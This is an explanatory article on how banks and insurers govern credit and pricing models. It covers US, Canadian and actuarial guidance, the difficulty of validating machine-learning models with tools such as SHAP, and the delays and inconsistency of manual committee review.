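# Governing AI models in banks and insurers: the limits of manual review and the case for automated monitoring

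## What is model governance in a bank or an insurer?

Banks and insurers rely on models for a large share of their decisions. In finance, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the likely cost of claims on a car insurance policy. Model risk is the potential for harm when a firm uses a flawed model or misuses a sound one. Model governance covers the rules, roles, reviews and controls that a firm applies to a model from design to retirement. Model risk management is the core of model governance. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) treats governance as the wider term, as do many firms, which include legal and compliance staff on their governance committees.

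Firms review models because every model simplifies, and the people closest to a model are badly placed to notice where the simplification fails. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shaped US practice with their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance traces model risk to two causes. A model may contain a fundamental error in its theory, data or code that makes its estimates inaccurate. Or people may use a sound model for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A bank can do this unintentionally if its customers or markets change while the model stays the same.

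The agencies also explained why a bank cannot rely on a model's users to check it. Users tend to challenge results that hurt them more than results that help them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume, for example, has little reason to question a model that approves too many people, because the bank bears the loss.

Suppose a bank makes unsecured personal loans, which are not backed by a house or car. It uses a machine-learning model, which is built from patterns in past loans rather than a formula an analyst wrote. The model uses the application form and the applicant's credit record to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The bank declines everyone whose estimate exceeds a set level, say 8%. If the estimates are too low, the bank lends to people who cannot repay. Estimates that are too high make it turn away people who would have repaid,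 and it never finds out because it has no repayment record for them. The example is hypothetical but ordinary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, already listed credit underwriting among the uses of AI in banks.

### The life of a model

The fullest current account of a model's life cycle comes from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, a model starts with a written rationale. The owner states what the model is for, which cases it covers and how people will use its output. For the loan model, the rationale might specify "one-year default on unsecured personal loans to individuals". If someone later wants to use the same estimates for credit cards, or to set the bank's reserves against loan losses, the rationale doesn't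 cover that use and it needs a new review.

The firm next gives the model a risk rating. OSFI asks firms to weigh quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio, and qualitative ones, such as complexity, autonomy, data reliability and the effect on customers. The rating determines how deep and frequent the reviews are, how much documentation the developers must provide and how senior the person approving the model must be. Most banks would probably rate the loan model as high risk because it is complex, it drives decisions that no person reviews individually, and a wrong answer can deny an applicant a loan.

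Developers then choose data and a method, fit the model and test it. They hold back a random sample of loans to check whether the model works on cases that were not used to fit it (out-of-sample testing), and data from a later period to check whether it still works over time (out-of-time testing). They also document each of these steps. Under a standard the Federal Reserve and OCC set in 2011, the documents should allow a person unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limits and the assumptions it depends on.

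After development comes validation, which people other than the developers should carry out or at least review critically. One part of validation is checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the model's purpose. Validators examine the choice of variables, the assumptions and the data, and compare the approach with alternatives. They also run sensitivity tests. For example, if raising an applicant's income by a few dollars moves the estimated default probability from 4% to 11%, the model is unstable.

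The other main part is outcomes analysis, which compares estimates with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which validators compare forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use, over the same length of time that the forecasts cover. Testing a model of one-year default therefore requires loans that are at least a year old. The OCC distinguished two properties that such tests can measure. Discriminatory power is the ability to rank borrowers from safer to riskier, and predictive power is the accuracy of the estimates. A model can have discriminatory power without predictive power. If the loan model overstated every applicant's probability by half, its ranking would still be perfect, and it would pass a test of ranking alone. But an applicant with a true probability of 5.4% would get an estimate of 8.1%, and the bank would decline a person it meant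 to accept. The loan model needs both properties because it works with a fixed cut-off.

Because a year is a long time to wait for back-testing results, the 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after launch, such as missed first payments. It said these should complement back-testing, not replace it.

Someone with the authority, often a committee, then approves, restricts or rejects the model. OSFI accepts known weaknesses in a model if the firm has compensating controls or can justify using it anyway, so a committee might let the loan model run only on loans below a certain amount until more evidence comes in. US regulators also allow a bank to start using a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, and suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

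Deployment, the move into live operation, can introduce new errors. If the development data recorded monthly income and the live system supplies annual income, even a sound model will produce wrong results. OSFI expects firms to check that live data match the development data and to retest the model in the live environment.

Ongoing monitoring then checks whether the model still performs as expected. Kurshan and colleagues describe reviews every quarter, half-year or year, with riskier models reviewed more often. Monitoring staff look for changes in customers, products and economic conditions, and compare performance with thresholds the firm set in advance. They should also study overrides, the cases in which staff set aside the model's output. In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently outperform the model, as a likely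 sign that the model needs revision.

If performance slips, the bank can recalibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed rates, without rebuilding it. In the example above, recalibration would correct the overstatement because the ranking was already right. If the fault is deeper, the bank needs to redevelop the model. Material changes go back to validation, and under the 2011 guidance banks were expected to test the old and adjusted versions against the same outcomes. If the adjusted version does not perform better, it is not ready to replace the old one.

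Governance continues after a model is retired. OSFI expects a firm to keep the retired model and its documents for a set period as a benchmark or a fallback. The firm should also watch for downstream effects, because other models may have been using the retired model's output.

### Who checks the model

Many banks divide this work among three groups, a system known as the three lines of defence. In the OCC's description of how the system applies to models, the first line is the business units that take the risk. In the example, the consumer lending unit owns the loan model and is responsible for its development and use. The second line is independent risk staff, who validate the model, monitor limits on its use and report disagreements with the business to senior management and the board. The third line, internal audit, checks that competent, independent people validated the model on time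 and that the business obeyed any restrictions, but does not repeat the validation.

The separation can be hard to keep in a small bank, where developers and validators may report to the same manager. In its handbook, the OCC suggested that these banks send disputes to a management committee, with that manager typically abstaining from the vote. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026 but did not ask banks to give up the three lines, which were common in banking well beyond models.

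The second line is supposed to provide effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get the model changed. Standing is the easiest of these to neglect, and without it the lending unit can ignore a validator's objections. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC proposed a practical test, which was to look for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. They also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

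Model governance depends on the firm knowing which models it has, so firms keep a central register called a model inventory. For every model, OSFI asks for at least an identifier, a description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin (in-house or from a vendor). Where the risk is more than negligible, the firm adds details such as the approved uses, known limitations, data sources, dependencies on other models, and the dates of the last and next review. The entries on data and dependencies let a firm see risks that a review of any single model would miss. For example, if a bank's loan model and reserve model both use data from the same credit bureau, an error in that data will distort lending and reserves at the same time, and the same error may make the reserves look adequate.

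### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US banks know the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The OCC had issued guidance on validation in 2000, and SR 11-7 also covered development, use and governance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. The guidance changed how banks staffed themselves. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, the largest US banks estimated that their teams of validation specialists had grown tenfold, and many still felt understaffed.

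SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Banks built fixed cycles, templates and reporting lines around the guidance, and some banks complained that examiners were treating its principles as a checklist. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's notice to national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew older material, including guidance on credit scoring models from 1997.

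The new text defines a "model" as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theory. The loan model meets this definition, but a rule that declines anyone with a recent bankruptcy does not.

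SR 26-2 also gives banks a clearer way to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies start with inherent risk, which comes from a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. They then consider materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much depends on the model's output, and a bank can often measure it, for example by portfolio size. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks counts as riskier than one that does neither. If the loan model is extended from a $20 million pilot to a $5 billion portfolio, its inherent risk and purpose stay the same, but its exposure becomes 250 times larger and the scrutiny should increase accordingly. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes that would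 make it material.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many or complex models. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. But in its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve asked for the earlier guidance to apply, as appropriate, to every banking organisation it supervised.

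SR 26-2 also drops the annual review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model. It puts less emphasis on independence too. The agencies now judge validation by its rigour and effectiveness rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation, which Orrick calls a notable shift. They still want challengers to be independent enough to stay objective, but SR 26-2 does less than SR 11-7 did to stop a bank from merging its validation team into its development team.

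SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, its first footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which is probably the better guide to practice. An examiner cannot fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can fault it for lending on a model that nobody has checked. In June 2026, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, relying on existing frameworks such as model risk management to do so, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

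Footnote 3 determines which AI models the guidance covers. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with limited human direction, as "novel and rapidly evolving", but includes all other AI models. The guidance therefore covers the loan model, even though it uses machine learning. It does not cover a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, although the agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to do so. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework, which, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), applies more to generative and agentic systems.

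### How insurers differ

The SR letters apply to banks. In the United States the states regulate insurers, and control over models has rested largely with actuaries, who price insurance and estimate future claims. Their main standard on models, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, took effect in October 2020. It describes a model in almost the same terms as SR 11-7 and calls for much of the same work, including testing, comparison with historical results and checks against held-back data. But it places these duties on the individual actuary, while the bank guidance places them on the firm. The actuary "may consider" review by a second professional. The standard does not require an independent validation team, though a large insurer may well have one.

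Insurers' pricing models face a kind of outside review that a bank's loan model does not. A state regulator reviewing car or home insurance rates can refer the underlying model to a team at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. The team assists with the review but leaves the decision to the state, according to the NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*

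Insurers also use models for different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) collects NAIC surveys of larger insurers from 2021 to 2025. Claims handling was the most common use among car insurers, at 80%, while 75% of life insurers named underwriting. These figures overstate actual use because they include companies that were only planning or exploring it. The life and health surveys also counted generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique, as machine learning. Errors in a claims model affect people who have already paid for cover. Cole and colleagues describe a lawsuit that policyholders brought against the health insurer Cigna after a report alleged that it had used an algorithm to reject claims without a physician's review.

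In Canada, the 2017 version of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covered only deposit-taking institutions. From 1 May 2027, its successor will apply to insurers as well.

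## Why do machine-learning models not fit a review built for statistical models?

A validator can check a statistical model for conceptual soundness by reading its formula and asking whether it makes sense. Kurshan and colleagues argue that governance developed around such models, which had clear assumptions, well-established relationships among variables and explicit programs. Machine-learning models are harder to read, as two versions of the loan model illustrate.

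### The same loans, two models

Suppose the bank builds the loan model twice from the same records. One version is a logistic regression, which Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe as the industry's preferred technique. It multiplies each fact about the applicant (x) by a weight, the coefficient (β), and adds up the results:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … 

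The total z is the logarithm of the odds of default, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns it into a probability. If one fact rises by one unit and the others stay the same, the odds of default change by a factor of e^β.

Suppose the coefficient on missed payments in the past two years is 0.69. Since e^0.69 is about 2, each missed payment doubles the odds of default. An applicant with a 5% probability of default has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. One more missed payment raises the odds to 0.105 and the probability to 9.5%, which is above the bank's 8% cut-off. A reviewer can check that the coefficient has the right sign, since missed payments should make a borrower riskier, and that a doubling of the odds matches the bank's experience. The results of these checks hold for every applicant, because missed payments enter the formula in only one place.

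The other version uses boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant missed more than one payment, and each path ends in a number. The software builds one tree, then another to correct the first one's errors, and so on. It adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability. A model with 500 trees of seven questions each contains 3,500 questions. Missed payments might appear in several hundred of them, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions. One more missed payment could double the odds for a renter with high debts and barely change them for a homeowner.

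The validator can print out all 3,500 splits and read any one of them, but understanding their combined effect is difficult. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, reports how much each variable improved the fit. But as Schwartz and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether a higher value makes an applicant safer or riskier. A neural network is even harder to understand because it passes the inputs through layers of weights that interact in non-linear ways.

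### Rules that nobody wrote

Kurshan and colleagues name a lack of explicit programming as one of the two fundamental ways in which AI differs from older models. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because software estimates the coefficients of a logistic regression from data too. But an analyst chooses which variables enter the formula and in what form, and can record the reasons. With boosted trees, the software also sets the thresholds and determines which variables interact.

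This makes the documentation standard hard to meet. The developers can describe the data, the settings and the test results. But if a validator asks why the estimate jumps at an income of $41,300, they can say only that a split there reduced the error on past loans. The jump may have a good economic reason or may be an accident of the sample.

Kurshan and colleagues also warn that the number of parameters in AI models is growing almost tenfold each year, which makes fine-grained review infeasible. That growth rate applies to the largest neural networks, not the typical credit model, but even a credit model with a few thousand splits has too many for a person to review one by one.

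### Assumptions that nobody listed

The other difference Kurshan and colleagues name is uncertainty about assumptions, but their paper is inconsistent on this point. They write that AI models "do not rely on assumptions", yet elsewhere describe models that age during long reviews along with their "underlying data and assumptions". AI models do rely on assumptions. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, take it as given that every model does, and want developers to state the assumptions and check them against the data.

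A basic logistic regression assumes that each variable has a linear effect on the log-odds and that this effect doesn't depend on the other variables. Statisticians have standard tests for both assumptions, and boosted trees make neither. Boosted trees still make other assumptions, but these are harder to test, and the software's output doesn't list them.

One assumption behind a review built for statistical models is that future borrowers will behave like past ones. Governance teams sometimes try to keep this assumption valid by limiting how long a model may run, according to Kurshan and colleagues. In payment fraud, however, tactics can change within days.

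Another assumption is that the labels are right, meaning that the records correctly show who defaulted. Even a careful definition of default involves choices. Schwartz and colleagues used data from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, and kept only loans that had been fully repaid or written off. This is sensible, but it excludes loans still in repayment, so the newest loans in such data tend to be ones that ended early.

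The model also relies on the sample representing the people it will score, but the sample leaves out applicants the bank declined. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, tried to address this by running a scorecard on 264 rejected applicants. None scored as low risk, which the researchers took as evidence that the scorecard generalised to such applicants. But the test shows only that the scorecard agrees with past rejections, and both could be wrong, because nobody knows whether those 264 applicants would have repaid.

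Logistic regression makes these three assumptions too, but a reviewer of a statistical method can start from a textbook list of conditions. For boosted trees, the reviewer has a set of settings instead, and some of those are implicit assumptions. For example, if the developer limits each tree to a single split, the model cannot represent any interaction between variables.

### What replaces reading the formula

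In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that a review of theory won't suit every model, and that for some, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical". Since the guidance counts complexity towards inherent risk, the boosted trees would also face closer scrutiny than the logistic regression. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find some irony in this kind of rule, because it makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

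Interpretability differs from explainability, though people often treat them as the same. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings, as with a small decision tree. It is explainable if a person can get reasons for its output, even from a separate tool applied afterwards. The best-known of these tools is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the variables.

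Suppose the average estimate is 4%, and one applicant with high debts and a recent missed payment gets 12%. If SHAP gives the model only the debts and averages over everything else, the estimate is 6%. With only the missed payment it is 7%. How much of the eight-point rise comes from each fact depends on which one SHAP adds first, so it averages over both orders:

| Order | Added by debts | Added by missed payment |
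|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 2 points (4% to 6%) | 6 points (6% to 12%) |
| Missed payment first | 5 points (7% to 12%) | 3 points (4% to 7%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |

The two SHAP values add up to the full 8 points, which is one of the method's attractions. Separately, however, the two facts add only 2 and 3 points, and the other 3 arise only when they occur together. SHAP splits those 3 points equally between the two facts, so the reviewer no longer sees the interaction.

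The full calculation covers every subset of variables. With 20 variables there are more than a million subsets, so the software uses approximations. The software also needs a background sample of borrowers to average over. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, points out that a fixed background sample goes out of date as borrowers change.

Another tool, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a simple model to cases close to the applicant's. Counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

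Sudjianto and Zhang recommend benchmarking the model against simpler models, to see whether the added complexity improves anything, and against more complex ones, to see what the bank gives up by not using them. They also suggest rebuilding the model on different samples and with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices. If the results change a lot, the model is unstable.

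Behavioural tests check how a model's outputs respond to different inputs, without examining its internal workings. A validator could take 10,000 real applications, add one missed payment to each and count how often the estimated risk falls. Boosted trees can fail this test, whereas a logistic regression with a positive coefficient on missed payments can't. Such tests can find faults, but they can't cover every case. With 20 variables and only five values for each, there are about 95 trillion possible applicants, so passing a test doesn't prove that the model has no faults.

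### How far to trust an attribution

Attributions matter beyond the validation team because US lenders must tell people why they were turned down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that a creditor must give every principal reason and include only factors it actually scored. One method the official commentary suggests is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed. A bank can do this by subtraction with a scorecard, but with boosted trees it needs an attribution method, and errors in that method can make the notice inaccurate.

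SHAP sometimes gives different reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a neural network that denies a loan to an applicant called Alice. The reasons vary substantially each time the researchers rerun SHAP, even though the model and the application stay the same. Using background samples of 100 cases, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials, they found this across several datasets and types of model, even where the model was highly confident. A bank could fix the random seed so that Alice always gets the same reasons, but that would only hide the variation.

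Retraining causes less trouble, at least for the most important variables. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed close to 79.5%. The customer's credit limit ranked first in importance among 79 variables in 96 models and second in the other four. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved much more, and one took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

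Overall agreement among the 100 rankings was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure probably overstates the method's consistency, because it includes variables that were almost certain to rank last, such as one for a payment delay that only two accounts had. The rankings are also based on importance summed over all accounts, so they don't show how stable the reasons are for any one customer.

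Changing the type of model makes a larger difference to the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two SHAP rankings of the variables had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. The rankings differed most between trees and linear models. In a linear model, a variable's attribution depends only on that variable, while in a tree it also reflects combinations with other variables.

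Both explanations can still be correct, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and the law requires the lender to explain only the model it used. The finding is a bigger problem for validators. If the top reasons look sensible, a validator may conclude that the model has found what really drives default, but another model with the same predictions might give different reasons.

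Attributions can still catch problems that a check of outputs would miss. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, even though gender influenced the decisions of one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. An attribution therefore seems more useful for finding questions to ask the developers than for proving that a model is sound.

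### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Two models can also be equally accurate overall and disagree about particular people. If each is wrong about 20 applicants in 100, but about different ones, they will disagree on 40. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites a discussion of it from 1989 and borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the problem it creates in lending. If one model denies a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the bank may struggle to justify the denial to the applicant.

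These conflicts can be common in credit data. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked at models whose error was within 1% of a reference model's. For 12.8% of home-equity applicants and 48.5% of applicants in a German dataset, at least one of these models reversed the decision. The German figure comes from only 200 people. Both figures count an applicant if even one model disagrees, so two models picked at random would conflict less often.

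With the same data and variables, logistic regression normally gives the same coefficients every time, though an analyst who chose other variables would get other decisions. Neural networks, and boosted trees that sample the data at random, can produce a different model with each training run, and a language model can answer the same question differently without any retraining. Back-testing doesn't reveal these differences, because all of these models pass.

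A validator can measure how far accurate models conflict on each person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes training many models on resampled data with varied settings, keeping the accurate ones and comparing their predictions. The bank would have to build dozens of models for each one it reviews, but it could then send the applicants with the most conflicting predictions to a loan officer.

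### The case for models that people can read

All of this assumes that the bank needed boosted trees. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that it often doesn't. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) summarizes her view that explanations of black boxes can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly. In her view, such models can match black boxes if their designers make good use of expert knowledge. If Rudin is right, much of the misfit results from the banks' own choice of models.

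Evidence from consumer lending strongly supports this view. Schwartz and colleagues compared three models on Lending Club loans by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Logistic regression scored 0.6653 and XGBoost 0.6687, so XGBoost would rank about three more pairs correctly in every 1,000. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds the curves together, scored highest at 0.6744. The researchers did not tune the models extensively, and XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. Even so, a validator can plot every curve in the EBM, and the team was able to cut its variables from 87 to 10 with little loss.

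An EBM can still learn an odd pattern. When the researchers let it combine pairs of variables, it rated people with high salaries and small loans as riskier than people with low salaries and large loans. They could see this because an EBM stores each pair as a separate term, whereas in XGBoost the same pattern could be scattered over hundreds of splits. In the 10-variable version, including nine pairs improved the results by at most 0.4%, so a bank could fix the problem by leaving them all out.

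A less drastic option is to keep the boosted trees and constrain them. A monotonic constraint can, for example, prevent the estimated risk from falling as debt rises. Koklev measured how such constraints affected AUC on five public datasets. On Lending Club loans, AUC fell by about 0.1%, though the constraints covered only three of eight variables. The result from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers is more convincing, because Koklev constrained six of its ten variables and AUC fell by only 0.2%.

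Results were worse on data about Polish company bankruptcies. Constraining 41 of 64 variables, with only about 7,000 companies to learn from, lowered AUC by 2.4% and worsened the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, by 12.9%. The Brier score would matter more to a lender with a fixed cut-off. Constraints also restore only part of the review, because the validator knows the sign of each constrained effect, as with a coefficient, but not its size.

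Sudjianto and Zhang add that even some neural networks are readable in a sense. Networks built from rectified linear units, a common component, divide applicants into regions and apply an exact linear formula in each. But a large network can have an enormous number of regions, so these formulas help more with explaining one decision than with reviewing the whole model.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the other side. It compares 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two new systems, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, performed best on average. Their developers had already trained them on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic, so a bank can supply its past loans as examples and get estimates back without fitting a model. This makes review harder, because some of the assumptions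 come from tables that the bank neither made nor chose. The gains were largest where data were scarce or defaults rare, which doesn't describe a big consumer loan book.

Banks also have a financial reason to accept complex models. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that machine learning could cut the capital a bank must hold by 12.4% to 17%. Deep learning has also done very well on text and networks of connected borrowers, according to Baesens and colleagues, and a model made up of a few curves is unlikely to replace it for tasks that use such data.

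For the loan model in the example, the misfit looks largely like a choice. A validator could reasonably require any model that is harder to read than an EBM to outperform one by a worthwhile margin before approving it. But an EBM trained only on approved applicants would have the same gap in its data as XGBoost, and its curves wouldn't show that gap.

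## Where does manual review lose time, consistency and accuracy?

A bank that gives up XGBoost for a model people can read still has to take that model through its committees. Kurshan and colleagues list 21 challenges in governing AI models at financial firms, and most concern this process rather than the mathematics. The list is a practitioners' diagnosis: one of the three researchers worked in JPMorgan's AI research group, and the paper reports no study of actual reviews. Many of the challenges overlap, and they fall into six groups by cause:

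| Cause | Challenges |
|---|---|
| A process built for older models | Rules designed for traditional models; models too large for fine-grained review; an assumption that conditions barely change |
| A long sequence of reviews | Feedback only after development; interlocking manual stages; reviews of a year or longer; models that age while they wait |
| No common standard | Case-by-case reviews; unclear accountability; no standard stress tests; an open-ended burden of proof |
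| Thin monitoring | Infrequent checks; few metrics; new metrics arriving faster than staff can handle them; reports made by hand; late detection and repair |
| Regulation | Complex and uncertain rules; models built to the strictest rule anywhere; limits on modelling methods |
| Cost | High compliance spending; high fines in spite of it |

The researchers propose building monitoring, reporting and some correction into the AI system itself. How much that could help depends on which parts of manual review take the most time.

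### The loan model goes to committee

Suppose the developers submit the finished loan model for review. Kurshan and colleagues describe reviews that involve model development, deployment, model risk, audit, the business line, legal and compliance. One review can contain others. For example, the legal and compliance stage may send the model to a fair-lending committee and to separate committees for particular countries. During each review, the model and its documents are locked so that nobody can change them. If a committee recommends a significant change, the developers make it, lock the new version and start the process again.

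Restarts can make a review take much longer than a bank planned. If a model must pass five committees in sequence and each takes six weeks, approval takes 30 weeks when no one objects. If each committee has a one-in-five chance of demanding a change that sends the model back to the start, the expected number of committee reviews needed to get five approvals in a row is (1/0.8⁵ − 1)/0.2, or about 10.3. The average approval time then rises to about 62 weeks, even if the developers make every change overnight. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a committee seeing a model for the second time should be quicker and less likely to object.

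The data behind the model gets older during the review. If the developers lock the model on 1 January 2026, the newest loans with a full year of repayment history date from the end of 2024. After a 14-month review, the bank starts using the model in March 2027, when those loans are more than two years old. By the first annual review, they are more than three years old.

Kurshan and colleagues attribute some of the restarts to timing. Regulators' requirements apply from the first design choices, but risk staff have backlogs and mostly look at finished models. If, in month eight, the fair-lending committee objects to the use of postcodes, the developers have to rebuild a model that they could have built without postcodes from the start. In the example, cutting the chance of an objection from 20% to 10% would reduce the average from 62 weeks to 42. A bank might manage that by holding a few early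 meetings, without any new software.

Reviews also differ between teams. Firms have templates and general guidelines, but reviewers often choose the steps and target metrics separately for each model, and the outcome can depend on how busy they are. A version of the loan model that ranks applicants correctly but gets their probabilities wrong could pass with one team and fail with another, depending on the metric each team chose. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. Giving two teams the same model would test it, but Kurshan and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

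Without a common standard, developers can't be sure when they have provided enough evidence. Capital models have industry-wide stress tests that show, for instance, how they behave in a severe recession. In 2020 most AI models in finance had no equivalent, so developers had to justify every parameter, variable and design choice, and a committee could still doubt that the model complied.

Having this many committees also makes it hard to tell who made a decision. The lending unit may want to approve more people and the risk staff fewer, and committees can make contradictory recommendations. If the developers remove postcodes at one committee's request and the model then underestimates defaults in some areas, each committee can say it approved only its own part.

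Some of the loss of accuracy comes from restrictions rather than delay. A US credit model may have to satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Fair Housing Act and several other laws, which federal, state and local bodies enforce. A bank that lends in several territories may find it easiest to build one model that meets the strictest territory's rules, which gives customers everywhere a less accurate model. Kurshan and colleagues also complain that firms restrict neural networks and models that keep learning after launch. This complaint looks weak for the loan model, since complexity added so little accuracy in consumer lending. It is more convincing for payment fraud, where a model that can't learn for a year is soon out of date.

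### How long a fault stays hidden

Once the model is running, the delay depends on how often someone checks it. If borrowers' behaviour shifts at a random moment between two checks, the average wait until the next check is half the interval. Staff then have to report what they found. Kurshan and colleagues describe developers who collect the data, write a report from a template and present it to numerous committees, which takes from a few weeks to months. Assuming two months for this step gives the following delays:

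| Checks | Average wait for a check | Average wait including the report | Longest wait including the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Quarterly | 1.5 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| Daily | 12 hours | 2 months | 2 months and a day |

If the bank makes 2,000 loans a month and the shift causes one extra default per 100 loans, yearly checks let through about 160 extra defaults before the committee learns of the problem. Quarterly checks let through about 70, and daily checks about 40. Nearly all of those 40 come from the time it takes to write and present the report, so a bank that buys a daily monitoring system but keeps its reporting routine loses much of the benefit.

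Uneven intervals lengthen the average wait. Suppose the bank averages one check a year, but backlogs make the gaps alternate between 6 and 18 months. A shift is three times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait for a check is 7.5 months instead of 6.

These figures assume that the first check after a shift detects it. That is optimistic for the loan model, because a borrower can take most of a year to default, so even daily counts of defaults may not reveal a shift for months. On the other hand, a bank may monitor a model more often than it formally reviews it. Kurshan and colleagues say the frequency stays close to the yearly minimum for many AI models, but again they don't say how many.

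Faster monitoring alone would leave most of the delay in place when the bank needs a new model rather than a recalibration, because the replacement joins the same queue. With yearly checks and the 14-month review, the new model launches an average of 22 months after the shift, and detection and reporting take 8 of those months. In the meantime, the bank can lower its cut-off or restrict lending.

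### What the figures support

The claim that a review often takes "a year or longer" is central to the case against manual review, but the evidence is thin. Kurshan and colleagues contrast it with the weeks or months given in firms' own guidelines, though they cite no records or survey. The claim presumably reflects what they saw at work. It's plausible, since each restart adds time, but it shouldn't be treated as a measured average.

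Recent surveys have more data on how often banks review models than on how long the reviews take. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, found that more than 75% of institutions review their highest-risk models every year, and about three in four fully validate them at least every two years. The survey predates SR 26-2, so these practices may already be changing. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* estimates that automation saves 30–50% of validation time, but doesn't give the current time in weeks. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, so the estimate calls for some caution. Validation is also only one stage of the process. If it takes three months of a year-long process, cutting it by 40% saves about five weeks.

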